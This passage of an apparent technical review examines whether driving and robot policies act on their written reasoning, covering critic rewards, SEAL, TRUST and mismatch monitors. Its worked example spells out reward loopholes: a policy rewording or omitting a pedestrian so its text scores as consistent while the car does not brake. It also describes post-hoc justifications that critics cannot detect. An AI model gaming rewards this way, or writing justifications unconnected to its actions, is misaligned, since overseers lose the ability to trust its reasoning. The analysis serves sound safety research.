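- Traces in which Gemini had introduced one subtle contradiction, for instance by rewriting the justification to argue for a different manoeuvre.

Gemini 3.1 Pro then labelled every link as consistent or inconsistent, using the camera image, a top-down plot of the path and a speed chart. Four people labelled 100 of the traces as a check. The critic, a fine-tuned vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, learned to reproduce Gemini's label for one link at a time. The table gives its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on consistent examples and its accuracy on inconsistent ones.

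| Link | Gemini matches human majority | Kappa, two people | Kappa, Gemini and one person | Critic's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image to scene | 87% | 0.48 | 0.50 | 81% |
| Scene to justification | 87% | 0.53 | 0.39 | 78% |
| Justification to decision | 95% | 0.69 | 0.72 | 94% |
| Decision to path | 88% | 0.60 | 0.63 | 88% |
| Justification to path | 88% | 0.59 | 0.63 | 90% |

The critic's accuracy is measured against Gemini's labels, so it inherits Gemini's mistakes. For the weakest link, from scene to justification, Foutter and colleagues defend Gemini's labels by noting that its kappa with the human majority, 0.52, is close to the average kappa between two people. That comparison favors Gemini, because a majority vote with ties removed is easier to match than one person's verdict. On the link from image to scene, switching from individual verdicts to the majority vote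 raised Gemini's kappa from 0.50 to 0.68.

The labels for this link may also fail to measure whether the justification follows from the scene description. The link is defined as the connection between the two, but Gemini is instructed to compare the justification with the image and ignore the description. Suppose a corrupted trace describes a crossing pedestrian as a parked car, but its justification still calls for yielding to the pedestrian. Under those instructions, only the description fails, and the justification passes because the pedestrian is in the image. The critic may therefore have learned little about whether a justification follows from the description before it.

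### One trace through all five checks

Suppose a car approaches a crossing at 8 metres per second as a pedestrian steps out. Its trace describes the pedestrian, justifies slowing to let them cross, and gives the decision "yield, lane keeping". The path, however, continues at the same speed. The critic might assign these probabilities of consistency:

- Image to scene: 0.95, because the pedestrian is visible.
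- Scene to justification: 0.95, because a pedestrian on the crossing is a reason to slow down.
- Justification to decision: 0.95, because yielding is what the justification calls for.
- Decision to path: 0.05, because the car doesn't yield.
- Justification to path: 0.05, because the car doesn't slow down.

With cₖ as the critic's probability for link k, the full reward is

r = −ADE + Σₖ ln cₖ + format

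where the format term is 1 for a well-formed output and −10 otherwise. The logarithms make one bad link expensive, however good the others are. Here the critic's part is 3 · ln 0.95 + 2 · ln 0.05, or about −6.1. If the car brakes and all five links score 0.95, it rises to −0.3.

The policy could instead change its description to say that the crossing is empty. The path would then fit the decision and the justification, but the description would contradict the image, and the critic's part of the reward would be at most −3.2. Because the description is checked against the image, the policy gains less from rewording than it would under a reward for agreement alone.

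A better loophole is to leave the pedestrian out of the trace. "The car continues along the road at its present speed" contradicts nothing in the image, and Gemini is told to count vague justifications as consistent with the path. Such a trace could also score −0.3, and then only the trajectory term would favour braking. If the human driver braked at 2 metres per second squared, continuing at a constant speed would give an ADE of about 12 metres.

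### What the critic added

Foutter and colleagues trained the policy on about 100,000 driving scenes from the United States, using GRPO without a KL penalty. They compared their reward with four others, starting each run from the same supervised checkpoint. The judge's reward is modelled on the reasoning grade in *Alpamayo-R1*. The table gives results for about 20,000 scenes from Germany, and Gemini scored the consistency.

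| Reward | ADE | All five links | Image to scene | Scene to justification | Justification to decision | Decision to path | Justification to path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised only) | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 48.0% | 68.5% | 95.1% | 60.1% | 43.2% |
| Trajectory only | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 51.7% | 72.7% | 95.5% | 73.6% | 59.1% |
| Judge | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 76.9% | 89.9% | 97.4% | 78.3% | 64.8% |
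| Own confidence | 5.55 m | 25.0% | 45.7% | 67.5% | 95.2% | 51.6% | 38.0% |
| Swapped reasoning | 4.20 m | 43.9% | 55.6% | 75.5% | 95.6% | 73.4% | 58.3% |
| Critic | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 69.2% | 86.4% | 97.3% | 82.5% | 71.1% |

The trajectory reward raised overall consistency by almost 16 points, although it does not measure consistency. Most of the improvement was in the two links to the path. This makes sense because the policy had learned to write text that fits the human driver's manoeuvre, so a path closer to the human's also fits the text better.

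The critic added another 18 points, but ADE was 3.7% higher than with the trajectory reward. It beat the judge by only 3.9 points, and by 2.4 points on American scenes (64.8% against 62.4%). The critic did better on the links to the path, while the judge did better on the scene and the justification. The judge compares the text with a reference description, so a text that leaves out a pedestrian can get a lower grade. *CAR-VLA* (2026) takes this approach further by comparing each section of the reasoning with its own reference, though that doesn't check whether one section follows from another. Nobody has tested the judge and the critic together.

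It's hard to attribute the critic's lead to its checking of every link, because the critic was trained on 40,000 labelled traces, while the judge was a general model with no special training. Alpamayo's full reward also includes a rule-based check of text against path, which the judge's reward leaves out, and that check covers the part of the chain where the critic had its advantage.

With 20,000 scenes, the standard error of a 3.9-point difference is about half a point. But this doesn't include variation between training runs, and Foutter and colleagues describe no repeated runs. In *Why2Speak*, results varied more among three runs with the same reward than they did between rewards.

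A more serious problem is that Gemini wrote the reasoning that the policy first imitated, labelled the critic's training data and scored the final results. Training with the critic therefore pushes the policy towards what Gemini labels consistent, including its labelling errors, while training with the trajectory reward doesn't. On four of the five links, Gemini's labels differed from the human majority's in 12% to 13% of decided cases, so a change in which errors occur could account for a 3.9-point lead. The human check also used traces from before reinforcement learning, when no policy had been trained to satisfy the critic. To test whether errors explain the lead, people would need to score a sample of the final traces without knowing which reward had produced them.

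### Rewarding the policy's own confidence

Two of the other rewards need no judge. With a as the path the policy has just produced and z as its reasoning, the confidence reward is

r = tanh(10 · [log p(a | o, z) − log p(a | o)])

This reward is positive when the reasoning makes the policy more confident in its own path. The model trained with it was slightly less consistent than the supervised model, at 25.0%, and its average displacement error (ADE) was much higher than with the trajectory reward.

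One likely reason is that a trace can raise confidence in a bad path as easily as in a good one. To test this, Sun and colleagues rewarded reasoning for making the model's own answer more probable, and the share of correctly named objects fell by 0.6 points compared with training without that reward. The share rose by 1.4 points when they used the reference answer instead. Ganai and colleagues' method also avoids the problem because it selects traces that help predict the recorded action.

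The formula also adds up log-probabilities over all 24 points, so an average gain of 0.0125 per point makes the total 0.3 and the reward 0.995, almost its maximum. GRPO would then rank many attempts by tiny differences. The comparison without reasoning is also unusual input for a policy that always reasons, so including any trace could raise the reward, whatever the trace says. *Why2Speak* found a related problem with a bonus for decisions that changed when the researchers cut the reasoning short. The bonus didn't make the model depend more on its reasoning, probably because cutting the text disrupts the format as well as removing content.

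The swapped-reasoning reward described earlier has a better control, because it compares the policy's own text with texts for other manoeuvres (here five per path) instead of with no text. Training with it gave an overall consistency of 43.9%, hardly different from the 43.4% with the trajectory reward. But the reward is meant to make the path depend on the text, and the five checks don't measure that, so the result doesn't show whether it worked. The published formulas for both rewards contain no trajectory term, although the researchers' names for them, ADE-Reason and ADE-Swap, suggest one. If only one reward included that term, the two results aren't comparable.

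*Reward Design for Reinforcement-Learning Fine-Tuning of Navigation Policies*, a student report by Wang from the same project, tested two versions of a reward for reasoning that made the human driver's path more probable. Neither beat the supervised model, but both had design faults. One relied on a small network to estimate the path, and the network's error rose from 6.5 metres without reasoning to 31 metres with it because it had never trained on states that followed a reasoning trace. The other counted only probability within 0.1 metres of the human path, which was too strict to give a useful signal. A simpler reward, based on how much the reasoning reduced ADE, gave an error of 6.10 metres, compared with 6.08 for rewarding accuracy directly. The runs were so short that the policy barely changed, and Wang concludes that the experiment neither supports nor refutes the idea.

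### Hazards inserted into real scenes

Foutter and colleagues expected faithful reasoning to help most in rare situations. They had Gemini add one hazard to each of 66 German camera images, such as a fire on the road, a car in the wrong lane or a fallen cyclist. Gemini then compared each model's output before and after the change. It scored the text, the path and their joint response from 0 to 2, and only a 2 counted as a success. The paper gives percentages, which correspond to these counts:

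| Model | Text responds | Path responds | Joint response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | 12 of 66 | 21 of 66 | 5 of 66 (7.6%) |
| Judge | 6 of 66 | 14 of 66 | 3 of 66 (4.5%) |
| Trajectory only | 11 of 66 | 16 of 66 | 3 of 66 (4.5%) |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 11 of 65 | 10 of 65 | 3 of 65 (4.6%) |

The researchers describe the critic's joint response as 1.6 times Alpamayo's, but that compares five scenes with three. If a coin toss had assigned each of those eight successes to one of the two models, a split at least this uneven would occur 73% of the time. The 95% interval for the critic's rate runs from about 3% to 17%. The sample is too small to rank the four models on joint response, though it does show that all of them usually fail this test.

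The other columns make it unclear what the joint response means. If the text and the path had responded to hazards independently, the critic-trained policy would be expected to get both right in about 3.8 scenes (12 × 21 / 66). It got both right in five, which is hardly more. In at least nine scenes, the path responded appropriately although the text didn't fully identify the hazard or call for a suitable reaction. The image may have influenced some of those paths directly, and others may have changed because of ordinary variation between outputs. Adding a harmless object to each scene would show how often the path changes without a hazard.

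### Would the path follow a different text?

A critic has access only to the policy's inputs and outputs. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a reward model that scores only generated text can't distinguish genuine reasoning from a justification invented afterwards. Pinocchio also receives the image and the path, so it can catch false or contradictory statements. However, it can't detect the bypass described earlier, in which a policy computes its path from the image and writes text to match.

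One result gives some reason to suspect such a bypass in this family of policies. In 336 scenes where both versions produced a complete path, Wang found path errors of 6.840 metres with reasoning and 6.841 metres without. The near-identical errors are little sign that the reasoning was useful, though the text could have improved some paths and worsened others. The text took up only about 5% of the model's input and mostly named manoeuvres, with little about distances or angles. Wang tested a supervised policy from the same project, so training with the critic could have changed the result.

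The missing experiment would be simple to run because the policy writes its text and path in one sequence. Researchers could replace "lane keeping" with "turn right" at junctions where both are possible, recompute the path, and measure how often it turns right, both before and after training with the critic. The swapped-reasoning reward already required the policy to process replaced text, so most of the software exists.

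Even a positive result wouldn't establish that the policy drives better, because all these tests are open-loop. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) gives an example from the AlpaSim driving simulator in which the reasoning called for a lane change that the road didn't allow, and the model followed it off the recorded route. In another scene, the reasoning was correct, but following it at full strength took the planned path far ahead of the recorded drive. Pinocchio's image checks might catch the first error, though they are its least accurate checks. In the second case, the text and path could be consistent at every link while the car still travelled too far.

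## Enforcing agreement while the policy runs

A developer can also leave the trained model unchanged and add a second system that runs while the robot or car operates. This system can choose an action that fits the text, correct the text before the policy acts on it, or raise an alarm when the text and action disagree.

### Choosing the action that carries out the plan

In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a robot can write a good plan and then move badly. They had trained a version of π0 to alternate between reasoning and acting, using the OneTwoVLA recipe. Each passage of reasoning lists the whole plan, the steps already done and the next sub-task. On familiar tasks, one of their policies always planned correctly, and most failures came from the motion.

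Their method, SEAL, has three stages for each sub-task:

1. Hypothesize: the policy samples ten action sequences from the same text and starting image.
2. Predict: each sequence runs in its own copy of the simulator. The policy receives the new images as it goes and continues until it is ready to reason again.
3. Verify: GPT-4o receives the first image of the episode, the final images of the sequence and the written sub-task, and judges whether the robot has achieved it.

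The robot carries out the first sequence that GPT-4o approves. If each candidate independently has a probability p of achieving the sub-task, the chance that at least one of K candidates does so is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

With p = 0.2 and K = 10, this is 89%. The robot now has ten chances to find a motion that fits the plan, but the policy itself hasn't improved.

The table gives success rates over 50 attempts per task for policies trained on LIBERO-100, the largest of three training sets. V-GPS, an earlier method, selects short action chunks with a learned value function and uses no reasoning text.

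| Test | π0 | π0 with V-GPS | Reasoning policy | Reasoning policy with SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 85% | 87% | 89% | 97% |
| Reworded instructions | 73% | 71% | 86% | 95% |
| Objects described differently | 72% | 81% | 81% | 91% |
| Objects added or replaced | 84% | 83% | 91% | 98% |
| New viewpoint and background | 28% | 23% | 25% | 45% |
| New combinations of learned tasks | 16% | 16% | 38% | 53% |

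SEAL outperformed the unassisted reasoning policy in every row. The gain on familiar tasks is probably closer to 6 points than 8, because the published results for the ten individual tasks average 91% without SEAL.

The benefit depended on the training data. With the smallest training set, SEAL didn't help with new combinations (success was 18% without it and 16% with it). Wu and colleagues explain that a policy trained on more varied data proposes more varied motions, which gives the verifier more to choose from. The test tasks differed between the three training sets, but two tasks were used with all three. On those two, SEAL lowered average success by 2 points with the smallest training set and raised it by 35 with the largest, which supports their explanation.

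Selection can't produce a motion that the policy never generates. On two new combinations involving a milk carton, success rose only from 2% to 4% and from 0% to 4%. *Commit2Drive* describes the same limit in MindDrive, a driving model that uses its stated decision to select one of several candidate paths. On most frames the candidates are all effectively the same manoeuvre, so selecting one over another has little effect.

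These gains also depend on perfect predictions. SEAL tries its candidate sequences in copies of the simulator that runs the test, so one that works in a copy will work in the test. A physical robot would need a digital twin or a learned world model, a network that predicts what happens after an action. *RL²-VLA* (2026) states that such models can introduce prediction errors and require substantial computation.

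Even in simulation, selecting among ten candidates instead of using one raised the average computing time per step from 147 to 347 milliseconds. That average is fairly low because one verdict covers a whole sub-task, but each GPT-4o query takes 7 to 10 seconds, and the robot can't begin a sub-task until at least one verdict has arrived.

### When the plan itself is wrong

GPT-4o checks the outcome against the written sub-task and doesn't receive the person's original instruction. Suppose a person asks for the cream cheese, the policy writes "pick up the butter", and eight of its ten candidates take the cream cheese anyway. The robot would succeed 80% of the time without selection, but a perfect verifier would make it take the butter every time.

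Wu and colleagues didn't test wrong plans, so nobody knows how often SEAL does this kind of harm. Their policy's plans were mostly right, which would have kept such cases rare. *Verify2Act* (2026) guards against wrong plans by using a world model to predict the result of each candidate plan and scoring that result against the goal before the robot moves. In its tests, a vision-language model alone proposed a correct plan in 93% of episodes, and Verify2Act raised this to 100%. The other methods carried out a wrong plan in 5% to 7% of episodes.

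That check is only as reliable as its world model. With a different world model, 38% of plans ran without approval because the system ran out of attempts to find one that passed. Approval also didn't indicate a better plan in this test, since approved plans succeeded 59% of the time and unapproved ones 67%.

### Correcting the text before the policy acts

TRUST, the method that Karnik and colleagues also tried on DeepThinkVLA, intervenes earlier, while the policy is still writing. A separate value model receives the image and the text so far and estimates

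V = P(the finished trace will be correct | o, text so far)

For driving, this is a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. Karnik and colleagues trained it on about 49,000 traces generated by Alpamayo-1.5, taken from scenes where Alpamayo-1.5 had contradicted itself across several samples. A judge model had labelled each trace, counting it as correct only if the images supported its claims and the manoeuvre suited the scene.

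If V falls below a threshold, TRUST takes the policy's ten most probable next tokens and changes their probabilities. For a candidate token w,

new probability of w ∝ π(w | o, text so far) · exp(β · g(w))

where g(w) is the value model's estimate after adding w, expressed as log-odds, ln(V / (1 − V)). The published formula also subtracts the average g of the ten candidates, but this cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The constant β sets the strength of the steering, and for driving it is 15.

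This steers the policy strongly. Suppose the policy gives "accelerate" a probability of 70% and "decelerate" 30%, and the value model estimates that the trace has a 40% chance of being correct with "accelerate" and 45% with "decelerate". Steering then raises the probability of "decelerate" from 30% to 90%. A small error in the value model could therefore reverse a correct decision by the policy.

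On 730 traces from new scenes, TRUST raised the share that the judge called correct from 75.9% to 90.0%. It fixed 76.1% of the wrong traces and made 5.6% of the correct ones wrong. Karnik and colleagues also tried sampling four complete traces and keeping the one with the highest value, which takes about as long as TRUST. That raised the share to only 85.9%, partly because it can't help when all four traces are wrong. On a sample of 100 scenes, a stricter second judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated 67.8% of traces correct before TRUST and 79.5% after.

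### Did the car drive better?

Karnik and colleagues then ran Alpamayo-1.5 on 888 simulated driving clips with and without TRUST. They focused on 300 hard clips, in which the car driven without TRUST had strayed more than 30 metres from the recorded path.

| Collisions | Unsteered | Best of four traces | TRUST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard clips (300) | 15.33% | 15.33% | 10.67% |
| All clips (888) | 16.22% | 16.33% | 15.32% |

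On the hard clips, collisions fell by 30%, from 46 to 32. Over all 888 clips, they fell only from 144 to 136, which isn't statistically significant. On the other 588 clips, they must have risen from 98 to 104.

The way the researchers chose the hard clips probably exaggerates the benefit. If they pick clips because one run went badly, the next run will tend to go better on those clips and worse on the others, even if the new text is no improvement. The results with TRUST fit this pattern. The average maximum distance from the recorded path fell from 67.3 to 59.6 metres on the hard clips, but the published averages imply that it rose from about 8.0 to 9.5 metres on the others. Choosing the best of four traces produced nearly the same pattern.

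This may not explain the whole fall in collisions, since the best-of-four method left collisions unchanged on the hard clips. A second unsteered run with a different random seed would show how large a fall to expect from chance. Without that run, the full set gives better evidence than the hard clips. On the full set, TRUST reduced the maximum distance by a significant 5.9%, and its effect on collisions is uncertain.

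TRUST also increases computing time by 81%. One step takes about 2.3 seconds on a high-end processor, and a car moving at 10 metres per second travels 23 metres in that time.

### More statements about braking, or more braking?

To test whether the car acted on the corrected text, Karnik and colleagues searched the traces from the hard clips for words such as "stop" and "yield". They compared the car's speed at each such statement with its lowest speed in three half-second windows over the following second. With TRUST, braking statements rose from 2,701 to 6,066, and the total speed change after them went from −8.4 to −24.0 metres per second. They take this as evidence that the reasoning is "actionable", meaning that correcting it changes behaviour in the intended direction.

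The total slowing would have grown even if each statement had the same effect as before, because there were 2.25 times as many statements. The total was 2.86 times as large, so the slowing per statement rose by only 27%. The absolute size of the slowing per statement is unclear. If the totals cover all 300 clips, it averages 3 to 4 millimetres per second, which is too little to count as braking. If they are averages per clip, it is a more plausible 0.9 to 1.2 metres per second.

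Overlapping statements could inflate the total too. If a car brakes at 1 metre per second squared for three seconds, two braking statements a second apart add 2 metres per second to the total, while four statements half a second apart add 4 for the same motion. Taking the lowest of three windows also makes small random changes in speed look like slowing. The share of statements followed by slowing would be more useful, but Karnik and colleagues don't report it for driving.

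The total therefore doesn't show that the braking depended on the text. Even if slowing per statement rose, the text might not be the cause, because more accurate text will more often call for braking in scenes where the image already makes the car brake.

Replacing the text while keeping the image the same is a better test. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 was approaching a yellow left-turn arrow, but it generated text telling it to accelerate because the light for going straight was green. Replacing this with an instruction to stop slowed the planned path towards a stop and reduced its minADE from 8.83 to 2.02 metres. This is one selected example, but it is consistent with the simulator tests in which false warnings slowed the same model. To measure the effect properly, researchers could take every moment at which TRUST changes "continue" to "brake", compute the path for each text from the same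 image, and compare the speeds.

Karnik and colleagues distinguish this question from correctability, which is whether the text can be corrected at all. TRUST also raised the accuracy of DeepThinkVLA's descriptions of what it was holding from 69.3% to 90.2%, without improving its success rate. A monitor that scores only the text would have counted both models as successes.

### Raising an alarm when the path doesn't match

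*Drive the Thoughts* tests how well a monitor can detect a mismatch between text and action, without changing either. It uses 150 pairs of text and path collected from Alpamayo-1.5 in simulation. People first judged whether each text was reliable, meaning that its claims fitted the scene, its manoeuvre was safe and its reasons supported the manoeuvre. Only 100 texts passed, and 43 of the 50 failures involved claims that the images didn't support. Of the 42 texts about lane changes, just 16 were reliable.

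Among the 100 reliable texts, 26 came with a path that didn't carry out the stated manoeuvre. The researchers tried to detect these with three monitors:

- The rule-based monitor imitates the consistency check from Alpamayo-R1's training, with a list of 200 phrases for reading the text.
- The ego-frame monitor gives the text and the path's raw coordinates to a judge model, which scores their consistency from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm.
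- The lane-aware monitor also gives the judge the car's distance from the centre of its lane, taken from a detailed map.

The lane information addresses a problem that made Manalu and colleagues' left-right scores hard to interpret. In one scene, the text called for a nudge to the left around a rubbish bin, on a road that bent to the right. The car did move left within its lane, from 0.96 metres right of centre to 0.54 metres left of it. But its path ended 6.58 metres to the right of its original heading, which seems to contradict the text if the lane is ignored.

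| Monitor and judge | Mismatches caught (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) | F1 | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 9 | 13 | 0.38 | 0.002 s |
| Ego-frame, Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 15 | 0.61 | not measured |
| Lane-aware, Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | 0.82 | not measured |
| Lane-aware, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 0.78 | 3.75 s |
| Lane-aware, Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 0.65 | 0.10 s |

F1 combines the share of mismatches caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Lane information helped all four judges tested. But Alpamayo produces a new plan every tenth of a second, and Jev, the only judge fast enough to keep up, raised a false alarm on 30% of matching pairs.

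Even the most accurate monitor would be hard to use at ten plans a second, because its false-alarm rate of 5.4% (4 in 74) would produce a false alarm about every two seconds. The researchers tested a stricter rule with a smaller judge, Qwen3.5-4B, which had to flag two plans in a row to raise an alarm. The share of alarms that were correct rose from 58% to 88%, but the share of mismatches caught fell from 88% to 60%.

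Mismatched paths were unsafe more often than matching ones (7 of the 26 mismatched paths, compared with 2 of the 74 matching ones). In a separate set of hazardous scenes, 5 of the 15 unsafe paths matched their text, so no consistency monitor could be expected to catch those 5.

All these error rates apply only if the unreliable third of the texts has already been removed, which nobody would have done in a moving car. The monitor could then flag a safe path because the text was wrong, or pass a dangerous one because it matched the text. TRUST's value model might be able to screen the texts, since it caught 86.4% of incorrect traces and wrongly flagged 10.3% of correct ones, but neither study combines the two. The alarms were also never connected to a response such as braking or replanning, so it's unknown whether they would make driving safer.

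*Commit2Drive* suggests a way to avoid the language problem. Its model outputs one of four speed decisions, and a fixed rule determines which of them a path carries out. For instance, a path counts as slowing if the car loses more than 1 metre per second over three seconds. The rule could detect paths that don't match the stated decision at run time, although the researchers didn't use it for that. It would still check each plan separately, and because the model replans at every step, the car can end up departing from a stated decision even if every plan matched its own text.

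### What each method needs from the policy

The methods behave very differently depending on whether the policy follows its text and whether that text is correct. The table shows how each method would behave if every verifier, value model and monitor worked perfectly.

| Situation | Choosing the action | Correcting the text | Raising an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text right, policy follows it but moves clumsily | Finds a better motion, if the policy proposes one | Changes nothing | Alarm |
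| Text wrong, policy follows it | Carries out the mistake | Fixes text and action | No alarm |
| Text right, policy ignores it and acts wrongly | Finds the right action, if the policy proposes one | Changes nothing | Alarm |
| Text wrong, policy ignores it and acts rightly | Can replace the right action with a wrong one | Fixes the text only | Alarm, though the action is good |

Choosing among candidate actions can make the robot's actions agree with the policy's text even if the text has no effect on the policy's own choices. The policy still computes each candidate in the same way, so its reasoning is no more faithful than before. But the robot's behavior now depends on the text, because the verifier would approve a different candidate if the text gave a different sub-task. Editing the plan could therefore redirect the robot, but only to motions that the policy proposes.

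Correcting the text, by contrast, helps only if the policy already acts on what it writes, and the benefit is limited by how strongly the text affects its actions.

The better method also depends on what causes the failures. Wu and colleagues' policy mostly planned well but moved badly, so choosing among motions was a sensible remedy. Zhang and colleagues' robot arm had the opposite problem when it got into difficulty, and correcting its text helped far more than aligning its motion with that text. They did the alignment during training to avoid repeated sampling at run time.
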